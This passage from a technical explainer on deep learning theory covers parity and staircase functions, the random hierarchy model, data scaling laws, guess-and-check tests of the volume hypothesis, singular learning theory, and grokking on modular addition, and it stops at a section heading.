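The loss stays flat because the network can't predict the parity better than chance without using all the relevant bits together. Barak and colleagues also analyzed an idealized network that multiplies *k* weighted sums, so each relevant weight grows in proportion to the product of the other relevant weights. If *k* is 3 and all three relevant weights start at 0.01, they take 90 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 9 more to reach 1. Barak and colleagues proved that when *k* is at least 3 and there are many bits, such a network spends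 nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%. In ordinary networks, they found that the largest change in any weight rose steadily while the loss was flat, and that this measure distinguished learning a parity from training on noise.

The theory doesn't yet cover all the successful experiments. The main theorem for multilayer perceptrons requires an even *k*, a particular kind of starting weights and batches on the order of *n*<sup>*k*</sup> examples, but the experiments worked even with single-example batches. These experiments used new examples throughout training. In preliminary tests with fixed training sets, some networks learned the parity only long after fitting every training example.

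### Staircase functions

A target becomes much easier to learn if simpler parts of it reveal the relevant bits one at a time. Compare

$$h_1 = z_1z_2z_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_2 = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3,$$

where the *z*'s are three unknown bits out of *d*, each 1 or −1. (The labels of *h*₂ are numbers, not classes.) Both functions depend on the same three bits, and *h*₂ looks more complicated. But *h*₂ has a correlation with the single bit *z*₁, which the gradient can pick up quickly. Once the network responds to *z*₁, it can treat inputs with *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₁ = −1 differently. When *z*₁ = 1, what remains to learn is *z*₂ + *z*₂*z*₃, which again has a term with just one bit. After the network learns *z*₂, the last term in turn requires it to find only one more bit.

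Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, introduced functions of this kind and proved that a layer-by-layer variant of gradient descent learns them in polynomial time. In experiments with residual networks, ordinary stochastic gradient descent also learned them. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, then identified almost exactly which functions of a few bits a wide two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to *d*. The function's terms must have an order in which each adds at most one new bit. This condition is necessary, and also sufficient except for special coincidences among the coefficients. It holds for *h*₂ but not for *h*₁, and it fails for *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₃*z*₄ because the last term adds two new bits.

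Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to larger jumps. A function's leap is the largest number of new bits that any term adds, with the terms ordered to make this number as small as possible. Abbe et al. conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need on the order of *d* steps for a leap of 1 and *d*<sup>*L*−1</sup> steps for a leap *L* of at least 2, with one new example per step. The table applies this to 100 bits, leaving out constants and logarithms.

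| Target | Leap | Steps, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄ | 1 | 100 |
| *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄ | 2 | 100 |
| *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

Adding the term *z*₁*z*₂ to a four-bit parity cuts the estimated number of training steps from a million to a hundred. In an experiment with 100 bits, Abbe and colleagues used a target whose terms had 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, with each term including all the bits of the previous one. The network learned the terms in order, with a plateau in the loss before each one. Abbe and colleagues have proved the formula only for two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure, and only for some functions of normally distributed inputs.

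Lazy training can't use such steps because its features are fixed. By the sum-rule argument used earlier for cubic functions, a fully connected network trained this way on 50-bit inputs needs at least 17,640 examples to reach a learnability of 0.9 on any three-bit parity, even if the target also contains simpler terms.

People can also supply the intermediate steps. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input was a set of *k* pictures of sloping lines, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped a certain way. Networks trained only on this label learned slowly, and made no progress when *k* was large enough. Networks that also received a label for each picture's slope learned much faster.

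### Worst-case hardness

In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only two hidden units is NP-hard. So no efficient method can find the best weights for every data set, unless there are also efficient methods for a large class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. Abbe and colleagues note that the result holds even if a network of the same size produced the labels, so that perfect weights exist.

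But a worst-case theorem only shows that *some* data sets are hard to fit. This one also covers only networks of a fixed, tiny size, and engineers can use larger networks, which fit even random labels. Because the theorem is only about fitting, it leaves open which functions networks can learn with low test error.

Cryptography gives a more relevant limit. If secure encryption is possible, no efficient method can learn every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this means that the tasks networks learn must have some special structure. Parity shows that depending on only a few inputs isn't always enough to make a function learnable, and staircases show one kind of structure that helps, but neither is much like real data such as photographs or sentences.

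### The random hierarchy model

Images and language have parts within parts. A picture of a face contains eyes, and an eye contains edges. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial classification task with this structure, the random hierarchy model, for which one can calculate how many examples a network needs.

To generate an example, one starts from its class and expands the class level by level. The version with pairs works as follows.

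1. Before any examples exist, random rules assign *m* different pairs of symbols to each class. These pairs are synonyms, because they all mean the same class.
2. Further rules assign *m* pairs of lower-level symbols to each of these symbols, and so on for *L* levels. No pair ever belongs to two different symbols.
3. For each example, choose a class and replace it with one of its pairs at random. Then replace each symbol in that pair with one of its own pairs, and continue to the lowest level.

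The network receives only the lowest level, a string of 2<sup>*L*</sup> symbols, and must output the class. With three levels, the class becomes two symbols, then four, then eight. That takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, each among *m* synonyms, so each class has *m*⁷ possible strings.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured how many examples deep networks needed to bring the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. For convolutional networks with one more layer than the task has levels, the number was close to

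$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of classes. Multilayer perceptrons with enough layers gave similar results. With eight classes, eight synonyms and eight symbols at each level:

| Levels | Symbols per input | Possible inputs | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |

With three levels, the network needs to train on only one in every 4,096 possible inputs. Each extra level doubles the length of the input and multiplies the number of examples needed by eight. The number of examples needed therefore grows as the cube of the input's length, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. Doubling the number of synonyms would multiply the number of examples needed by eight with three levels and by 16 with four.

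The formula comes from asking when a network can recognize synonyms, which are pairs with the same meaning. Synonyms are interchangeable, so in any given position, any two synonyms occur equally often with a given class. Pairs with different meanings usually differ in these frequencies, because the rules are random. Someone with enough examples could therefore find synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each class.

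In the three-level task, the class frequencies of different pairs typically vary by about 35% of their average. The 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs and eight classes make 512 combinations. With 512 examples, each combination occurs about once in a given position, so the random error in each count is about 100%, which hides the differences. With 4,096 examples, each combination occurs about eight times and the random error falls to 1/√8, or about 35%, the same size as the differences. In general, with *P* examples and *v* symbols, the random error is √(*n*<sub>*c*</sub>*mv*/*P*) and the relative size of the differences is √(*mv*/*m*<sup>*L*</sup>). The two are equal when *P* = *n*<sub>*c*</sub>*m*<sup>*L*</sup>.

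Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues showed that in a simplified network that receives one pair, the first gradient step changes the weights by amounts that depend on the pair's class counts, so synonyms get nearly the same internal representation. In trained deep networks, swapping synonyms in the input stopped affecting the later layers at about the same number of training examples at which test error dropped. Once a network treats synonyms alike, it can in effect replace each pair with a single symbol. This halves the length of the input, and later layers can repeat the process.

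Networks that couldn't build such representations needed far more examples. Two-layer networks needed a number proportional to the number of possible inputs, even when allowed a higher test error. For deep networks with lazy training, the number of examples needed also grew exponentially.

Even deep networks need correlations between parts of the input and the label. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules under which every pair of symbols occurred equally often with every class, the accuracy of deep convolutional networks stayed close to chance, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, this version of the task is the parity problem.

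These results give a plausible reason why networks can learn images from limited data, but the evidence that real images work this way is indirect. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, which gives an estimate of about 1,000 to 30,000 examples needed. This wide range is comparable to what modern networks need, but nobody measured the number of levels or synonyms in the photographs. The model also has no ambiguous parts and no errors in its rules, and all its synonyms are equally common.

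### Scaling laws

On the random hierarchy model, test error drops fairly sharply at a certain number of examples. Large networks trained on natural data usually improve more gradually, following the scaling laws mentioned in the first section. For the amount of data, the law is

$$\text{loss} \approx L_\infty + A\,P^{-\alpha},$$

where *P* is the amount of training data, $L_\infty$ is a floor that more data can't lower, and *A* and α are constants. Similar laws hold for the number of weights and the amount of computing. If α is 0.1, doubling the data removes about 7% of the loss above the floor, and if α is 0.3, about 19%.

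There are several competing explanations for why the loss follows a power law. One is that the data lie near a surface with *D* dimensions. The distance between neighboring examples then shrinks like *P*<sup>−1/*D*</sup> as the number of examples *P* grows, and the error may shrink as a power of that distance. Another is that a task consists of many separate pieces of knowledge, some needed far more often than others. If the frequencies of these pieces follow a power law and a network learns the most common ones first, the loss from the pieces it hasn't learned yet also follows a power law. A third is that networks store more features than they have units, which can produce power laws even when the features themselves don't follow one.

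Simon and colleagues say the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimizer. A power law by itself is weak evidence for any of these explanations, since they all predict one. Predicting the exponent would be a better test, but none of them can yet do so reliably.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, tried to predict the exponent for language models from two measurable properties of text, the exponents γ and β. The uncertainty about the next token falls toward its floor like *n*<sup>−γ</sup> as the model uses *n* preceding tokens, and the strongest correlation between tokens *n* places apart shrinks like *n*<sup>−β</sup>.

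The derivation compares signal and noise, as in the random hierarchy model. With *P* tokens of training text, random error in a measured correlation is about *P*<sup>−1/2</sup>. Correlations are therefore detectable only up to the distance *n*\* at which *n*<sup>−β</sup> equals *P*<sup>−1/2</sup>, which gives

$$n^* \sim P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

If the network quickly learns to use all the context up to that distance, its remaining loss comes from the context beyond it. That loss is proportional to (*n*\*)<sup>−γ</sup>, so

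$$\text{loss} - L_\infty \;\sim\; P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, doubling the text should therefore remove about 12% of the loss above the floor, and doubling the usable context should require about 3.4 times as much text. The predictions agreed with the measured losses of small transformers trained from scratch, within the error ranges and over most of the data sizes tested. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of data. These curves nearly coincided when Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled them with the measured γ and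 β, which is a stricter test than matching a single slope.

The prediction has no adjustable constants, but it requires some training first to measure γ. Almost every long context in a text occurs only once, so counting can't give a reliable estimate. Cagnetta and colleagues trained language models on the text and measured how their loss fell with context length. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The researchers also had to choose how to measure β for WikiText, because the correlations follow one power law at short distances and another at longer ones. They used the short-range law because the usable context in their experiments fell within that range.

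The theory covers only the effect of more data, not of more weights or computing. It also assumes that a network quickly learns to use as much context as its training data allows. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this for contexts of up to 12 tokens but expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. The usable context in their experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest language models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time. Some architectures may also improve faster than the exponent predicts. Convolutional networks do so on some artificial hierarchical data, because they apply the same weights at every position.

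## Replacing gradient descent with random guessing

Many of the results so far attribute generalization to gradient descent, which widens margins, learns strong patterns first and builds features step by step. A direct way to test these explanations is to replace gradient descent with guess and check. This procedure draws all of a network's weights at random, and repeats until it finds a network that classifies every training example correctly. It doesn't favor any of the networks that fit over the others, so if the networks it finds generalize, the reason is the architecture and the data.

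Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, reported that networks with randomly guessed weights generalize about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more space than those that don't, so almost any search will find good ones. Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence about this hypothesis.

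### Why guessing can generalize at all

Suppose that the labels contain no mistakes and that a single guess has probability *p* of computing the right function. Such a guess always fits. A network with a true error above ε can also fit, but only by luck. It gets each example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all *n* examples with a probability of at most *e*<sup>−ε*n*</sup>. Guess and check returns a random member of the set of networks that fit, and this set always has a total probability of at least *p*. Hence

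$$\Pr[\text{true error} > \varepsilon] \;\le\; \frac{e^{-\varepsilon n}}{p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. If *p* is one in a million, about 340 examples suffice for 5% error at 95% confidence. If *p* is 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, about 14,000 suffice, although the right function would take an average of 2<sup>1,000</sup> guesses to turn up, a number with 302 digits. The expected number of guesses grows like 1/*p*, but the number of examples grows only like its logarithm.

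The same formula applies to a learner that picks any fitting function from a class of 1/*p* functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains why. Guess and check takes 1/*p* guesses on average to find the right function, so it in effect picks the first function that fits from a list of about 1/*p* candidates drawn at random, independently of the data. The number of weights matters only through its effect on *p*.

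The bound also passes the random-label test. If coin flips decide the labels, a guess fits *n* of them with an average probability of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Then ln(1/*p*) is typically at least 0.69*n*, and the formula allows an error of 69% or more, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing each label at random.

### Random weights favor simple functions

The bound is useful only if *p* is not too small for the functions people want to learn. Even a single perceptron gives some functions much more probability than others. For example, a perceptron might have two inputs, each +1 or −1, with both weights and the offset drawn from the same bell curve. There are 16 ways to label the four possible input pairs, so each labeling would come up 6.25% of the time if all were equally likely. Instead, each of the six labelings that depend on at most one input comes up 10.8% of the time, and each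 of the eight that single out one pair, such as both inputs being +1, comes up 4.4% of the time. The other two, XOR and its opposite, never come up.

The differences are far larger in networks with more layers. According to the review by Pakman and colleagues, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in 2019 that the probabilities of different functions vary by orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially as the functions get more complex. This simplicity bias comes from the architecture and exists before any training. In 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues found that weakening the bias, by choosing settings that make random networks compute more erratic functions, made networks generalize worse.

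### Tests with up to 32 examples

Guessing is so slow that it works only on tiny tasks. With two classes and 32 examples, random labels would all be correct about once in four billion tries. Chiang and colleagues therefore used only 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. They first confirmed that the network could fit the training images perfectly while misclassifying 10,000 test images. They then repeatedly drew all the weights uniformly at random between −1 and 1 until the network fit the training images.

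The guessed networks were much more accurate than linear models and about as accurate as trained networks with the same loss. Multiplying all of LeNet's weights by a constant can make the loss of a correct network arbitrarily low, so Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights before computing the loss, then grouped the networks by that loss. In slides about the work, they acknowledge that without this grouping, trained networks do much better than guessed ones, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

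Chiang and colleagues also tried ten classes and up to 1,000 examples. Guessing is impossible at that scale, so they used two searches that don't compute gradients, including pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. Accuracy was again similar to that of stochastic gradient descent. But a search that moves step by step toward a better fit also favors some solutions over others, and they say that these runs don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

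Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the trained networks' accuracy depended on their starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets by each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When training started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 experiments, the trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and the guessed ones 82.8%. When training started from the smaller weights that engineers normally use, the trained networks averaged 96.3%.

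Rescaling a layer of this network changes none of its answers, so the size of the starting weights doesn't affect guessing. It greatly affects gradient descent, however, because large weights produce large outputs. The loss is then almost zero as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, so the gradients nearly vanish and training stops with the boundary still close to some of the examples. Peleg and Hein concluded that the earlier experiments had compared guessing with training that had barely begun.

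In another experiment, gradient descent started from randomly guessed networks that already fitted all the training images. Test accuracy improved in almost every case and reached about the same level as from an ordinary start. So in this setting, the networks that generalize best occupy only a small part of the space of networks that fit the training images, and gradient descent moves toward them.

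Changing the network's size helped separate the effects of training and architecture. In LeNets, multilayer perceptrons and small residual networks, widening the layers made trained networks more accurate but left guessed ones about the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Adding layers made guessed networks worse and trained ones worse or no better, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They note that deeper networks do well when there is enough data.

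Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessing improves with width. Peleg and Hein attribute their different result to how the loss is rescaled. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the size of its weights, which is a poor estimate of how sharply the output changes with the input, and the error in that estimate depends on the width. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they measured on the data, wider guessed networks did worse at equal loss. They therefore based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no rescaling.

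### Measuring volumes with more data

Physicists use the Wang–Landau method to measure volumes too small for random sampling. It takes a random walk through the possible weights and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk always accepts a step to a combination with a lower estimate, and accepts a step to one with a higher estimate with probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one. Each visit raises the estimate for the combination visited, so the walk increasingly avoids common combinations. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to proportional to the true numbers. Even if one kind of network is a billion times rarer than another, the walk visits both, and their estimates differ by about a factor of a billion.

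*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Ge Zhang, 2022) applied the method to a small network that classified points on spirals. Among the networks that fitted the training data, the most common had high test accuracy, which increased with depth. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several kinds of task, and an earlier version of the paper (2025) mentions networks with up to a million weights. At low training loss, the most common networks generally did better than those that stochastic gradient descent reached. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues point out that it disappeared in one example when the network was wide enough.

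These results come from larger training sets than Peleg and Hein's, which may explain why the two seem to contradict each other. Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 or 600 training images from ten classes. Their three networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Even with this simplification, the longest measurement took 645 hours. The table gives, in percent, the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training data, followed by the average accuracy after full-batch gradient descent.

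| Data set | Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST | Wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
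| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

The advantage of gradient descent was between 21 and 30 points with 30 training examples, but only between 5 and 14 points with 600. Test accuracies also clustered more tightly around the most common value as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture increasingly determines the outcome as data increase. This would explain why the earlier experiments disagreed.

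The table supports this resolution less firmly than the falling gaps suggest. Every gap shrank between 30 and 300 examples, but between 300 and 600 the gap for the deeper network on MNIST grew. When Pakman and colleagues used stochastic instead of full-batch gradient descent, three of the six gaps grew over that range. The gap in points also has to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. For the base architecture on MNIST, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the trained one with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the second 300 examples didn't improve gradient descent's accuracy in two of the three networks, so part of the narrowing there may come from poor training. Gradient descent has difficulty with weights that can only be +1 or −1,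 because it can't change them in small steps.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (*Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, 2025) studied the role of data with a different definition of volume, the size of the region of low training loss around one trained network. They estimated it by moving away from the trained weights in 500 random directions and recording how far they could go before the loss exceeded a threshold. A multilayer perceptron trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images classified 97.7% of test images correctly, and one trained on 60 images classified 67.5% correctly. Both networks fit the 60 images, but when Fan and colleagues computed the loss on those images alone, the region around the more accurate network was much smaller than the region around the other.

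With little data, the worse network's region has the larger volume, which may be why training on 60 images never finds the better network. Adding images shrinks both regions, but the worse network's shrinks faster and soon disappears, because that network misclassifies the new images. Fan and colleagues also trained networks on extra images with wrong labels. The regions around these networks were usually smaller still, so most small regions probably don't contain good networks.

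The pattern sometimes failed on two artificial tasks with larger training sets, where the network that training found had a smaller region than one trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could together outweigh a large one. This may be right, but they can't check it with a method that measures one region at a time. The method also measures only along straight lines, and the longest of the 500 distances dominates the result because the space has so many dimensions.

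### Theorems about random networks that fit

Small computations take up a large share of the space because many of a large network's weights can take any value while it performs one. An earlier example computed the parity of three bits out of 50 with three hidden units and 157 weights, each of which can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Suppose a network with 1,000 hidden units has 52,001 weights drawn at random from the same five values. It computes the parity whenever three particular hidden units reproduce the small network and the other 997 have an output weight of zero. The incoming weights of those 997 units can be anything, so only 157 + 997 = 1,154 weights need particular values, and *p* is at least 5<sup>−1,154</sup>. By the formula above, about 37,000 examples are enough for 5% error at 95% confidence. If all 52,001 weights had to be right, the formula would give 1.7 million.

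No computer could finish this guessing. If one could, guess and check would generalize on parity, a task where gradient descent has trouble even finding the relevant bits.

Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2024. They assumed that the weights come from a finite set of values, that the labels contain no errors, and that a narrower "teacher" network produced the labels. Under these assumptions, a random network that fits the data generalizes much better than one would expect from its size, because so many settings of the larger network's weights reproduce the teacher.

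With continuous weights the counting argument fails, because the chance of drawing any exact value is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this problem by letting each copied weight vary within a small interval around its original value. They give the extra units strongly negative offsets and only weak input from the copied units, so that they output zero, which leaves most of their other weights free. If a network of width *w* and depth *d* can compute the target, a random fitting network of width *W* and depth *D* has an error of at most about

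$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Doubling *W* doubles the bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. The large network adapts to the *smallest* network that explains the data, and nobody needs to know in advance how small that is.

The theorem assumes units that output zero for negative sums, inputs of limited size, and weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range. The small network must come within half of a chosen tolerance of the right output on every possible input. "Error" means the share of inputs on which the large network's output differs from the right output by more than the full tolerance. Madhow and Wang prove similar results for classification. The factor *d* appears because small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, and this factor can be much smaller for networks less sensitive to such changes.

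They also allow some wrong labels, which the random network must still fit. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, their bound settles near *W*ε, provided the depth grows in proportion to the number of examples. Test error that rises with the share of wrong labels matches the tempered overfitting seen in experiments. But with 1% wrong labels and a width of 100, *W*ε is already 1, so the bound doesn't limit the test error of most practical networks. For a fixed share of wrong labels, the bound also eventually grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, which real test errors don't do.

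Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guessing can also fail. They studied matrix factorization, in which a network represents a table of numbers as a product of random matrices and has to recover a hidden table from a limited number of measurements. Guess and check gets worse as these networks get wider, but better as they get deeper. To their knowledge, the width result was the first proof that guessing does worse than gradient descent.

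A table with two rows and two columns shows why. Suppose three entries are known, 2 and 4 in the first row and 3 at the start of the second. If the hidden table has rank one, so that each row is a multiple of the other, the missing entry is 6. A product of two matrices with a single hidden unit between them always has rank one, so any guess that fits the known entries must give 6. With many hidden units, each entry is a sum of many random terms, so the four entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, and knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. Depth has the opposite effect. Each further random matrix stretches some directions more than others, so after many layers one direction dominates and the product is close to rank one. Depth therefore helps only if the hidden table is also close to rank one. Gradient descent from small weights tends to find low-rank tables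 even in wide networks.

This does not contradict Madhow and Wang. Their bound grows with *W*, so for a fixed number of examples it also guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures these volumes near the best weights by how fast the region of low loss shrinks as the tolerance ε gets smaller. With a single weight and the loss *w*², the loss is at most ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, so the region shrinks as the square root of the tolerance. With the loss *w*⁴, it shrinks only as the fourth root. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the two regions are 0.02 and 0.2 wide. At 0.00000001, they are 0.0002 and 0.02 wide, so the second region has gone from ten times as wide as the first to a hundred times as wide.

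In general, the volume behaves like

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴, and the whole number *m* is 1 in both cases. If the loss curves upward in every direction, as in most classical statistical models, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks, many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged, so λ can be much smaller.

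For example, suppose a network's output is *w*₁*w*₂ times its input and the right output is always zero, so the loss is proportional to (*w*₁*w*₂)². If both weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, this squared product has a 5.6% chance of being below 0.0001. For the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², which has a single minimum, the chance is only 0.008%. The first chance is higher because either weight can take any value once the other is zero. A network with more units than its task requires has many such ways to vary its weights without increasing the loss, so simple targets tend to have a low λ.

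Watanabe's theory connects λ to learning through Bayesian prediction, which averages over all possible weights and gives more influence to those that predict the training data well. This is like guess and check, except that poor fits get less influence instead of being rejected. With *n* training examples, the expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible loss by about λ/*n* when *n* is large. A classical model with 10,000 weights would have λ = 5,000, so with a million examples the excess would be 0.005, compared with 0.00005 if λ were 50.

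The formula describes a fixed network as the training set grows without limit. It's less clear how well it applies when weights outnumber examples, which is the case that needs explaining. Exact values of λ are also hard to derive for large networks, and estimates based on sampling near the trained weights describe only that neighborhood. The theory is about Bayesian averaging, so applying it to gradient descent requires a further argument.

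### Does volume explain generalization?

Pakman and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis, but they call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. As in the no-free-lunch theorems, the correct labels for new inputs could change while the training data stayed the same. The same weights would still fit the training data and every volume would be unchanged, so volume alone cannot explain why networks generalize.

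They think the hypothesis follows from two other claims, that random weights mostly produce simple functions and that the tasks people care about are simple. Once both are established, calling the good region large adds nothing. This seems right, but the hypothesis also includes a testable claim, that the choice of optimizer hardly matters. That claim is clearly false with 16 training images, since gradient descent raised accuracy from about 83% to 96%. With 600, whether it holds depends on the data set and on how one measures the gap.

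The theorems partly explain simplicity bias by deriving it from the many ways a large network can contain a small one. They cover targets that a small network can compute, but we don't know how small a network can be and still label photographs correctly. We therefore don't know how much of an image classifier's success comes from this redundancy and how much from gradient descent.

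## A network that learned modular addition: what reading its mechanism explains

The theorems about random networks rely on a small computation inside a large network. For a few simple tasks, researchers have found such a computation by studying trained weights. The best-known case is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113. Its weights carry out an algorithm, called its mechanism, that people can follow to see why the network gives the right answer for sums it never trained on.

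### Grokking

Addition modulo *p* keeps only the remainder after division by *p*. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 6 is 2. The whole task fits in a table with *p* rows and *p* columns, where each entry is the answer for one pair of numbers. The network trains on some of the entries and has to fill in the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 4 comes after 3.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables for a dozen operations. When a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000. They called this late jump grokking. Anyone who had stopped training after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network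 could only memorize.

The delay depends on the amount of data. With large training sets, training and test accuracy rise together. When the network trained on 25–30% of the table for combining permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, removing 5% would make generalizing take five to eight times as long. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes to the training procedure. On one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network never generalized, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

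### An algorithm made of rotations

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network computes. Their main example is a one-layer transformer trained on 30% (about 3,830) of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113. An embedding turns each number into a list of 128 values. An attention layer combines the lists for the two numbers, a hidden layer of 512 ReLUs processes the result, and an output layer scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network has about 227,000 weights, or 59 for every training pair. It fitted its training pairs early on, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

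The algorithm turns addition into rotation. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The number *a* corresponds to the point at angle *wa* on a circle.

1. The embedding gives the coordinates of the points for *a* and *b*, which are the cosines and sines of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention and hidden layers combine them into the point at angle *w*(*a* + *b*), using cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching identity for the sine.
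3. For each possible answer *c*, the output layer computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The score for *c* is the sum of these cosines over several frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*, so the right answer always scores highest. The algorithm doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder, because a full turn brings a point back to where it was.

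The table shows the scores for 3 + 6 modulo 7.

| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency picks out the right answer, but scores it only 0.38 above the best wrong answer. Using all three frequencies raises this lead to 3.5. Modulo 113, one frequency gives a lead of just 0.0015, which small errors would erase. Nanda and colleagues' network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

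### Evidence for the mechanism

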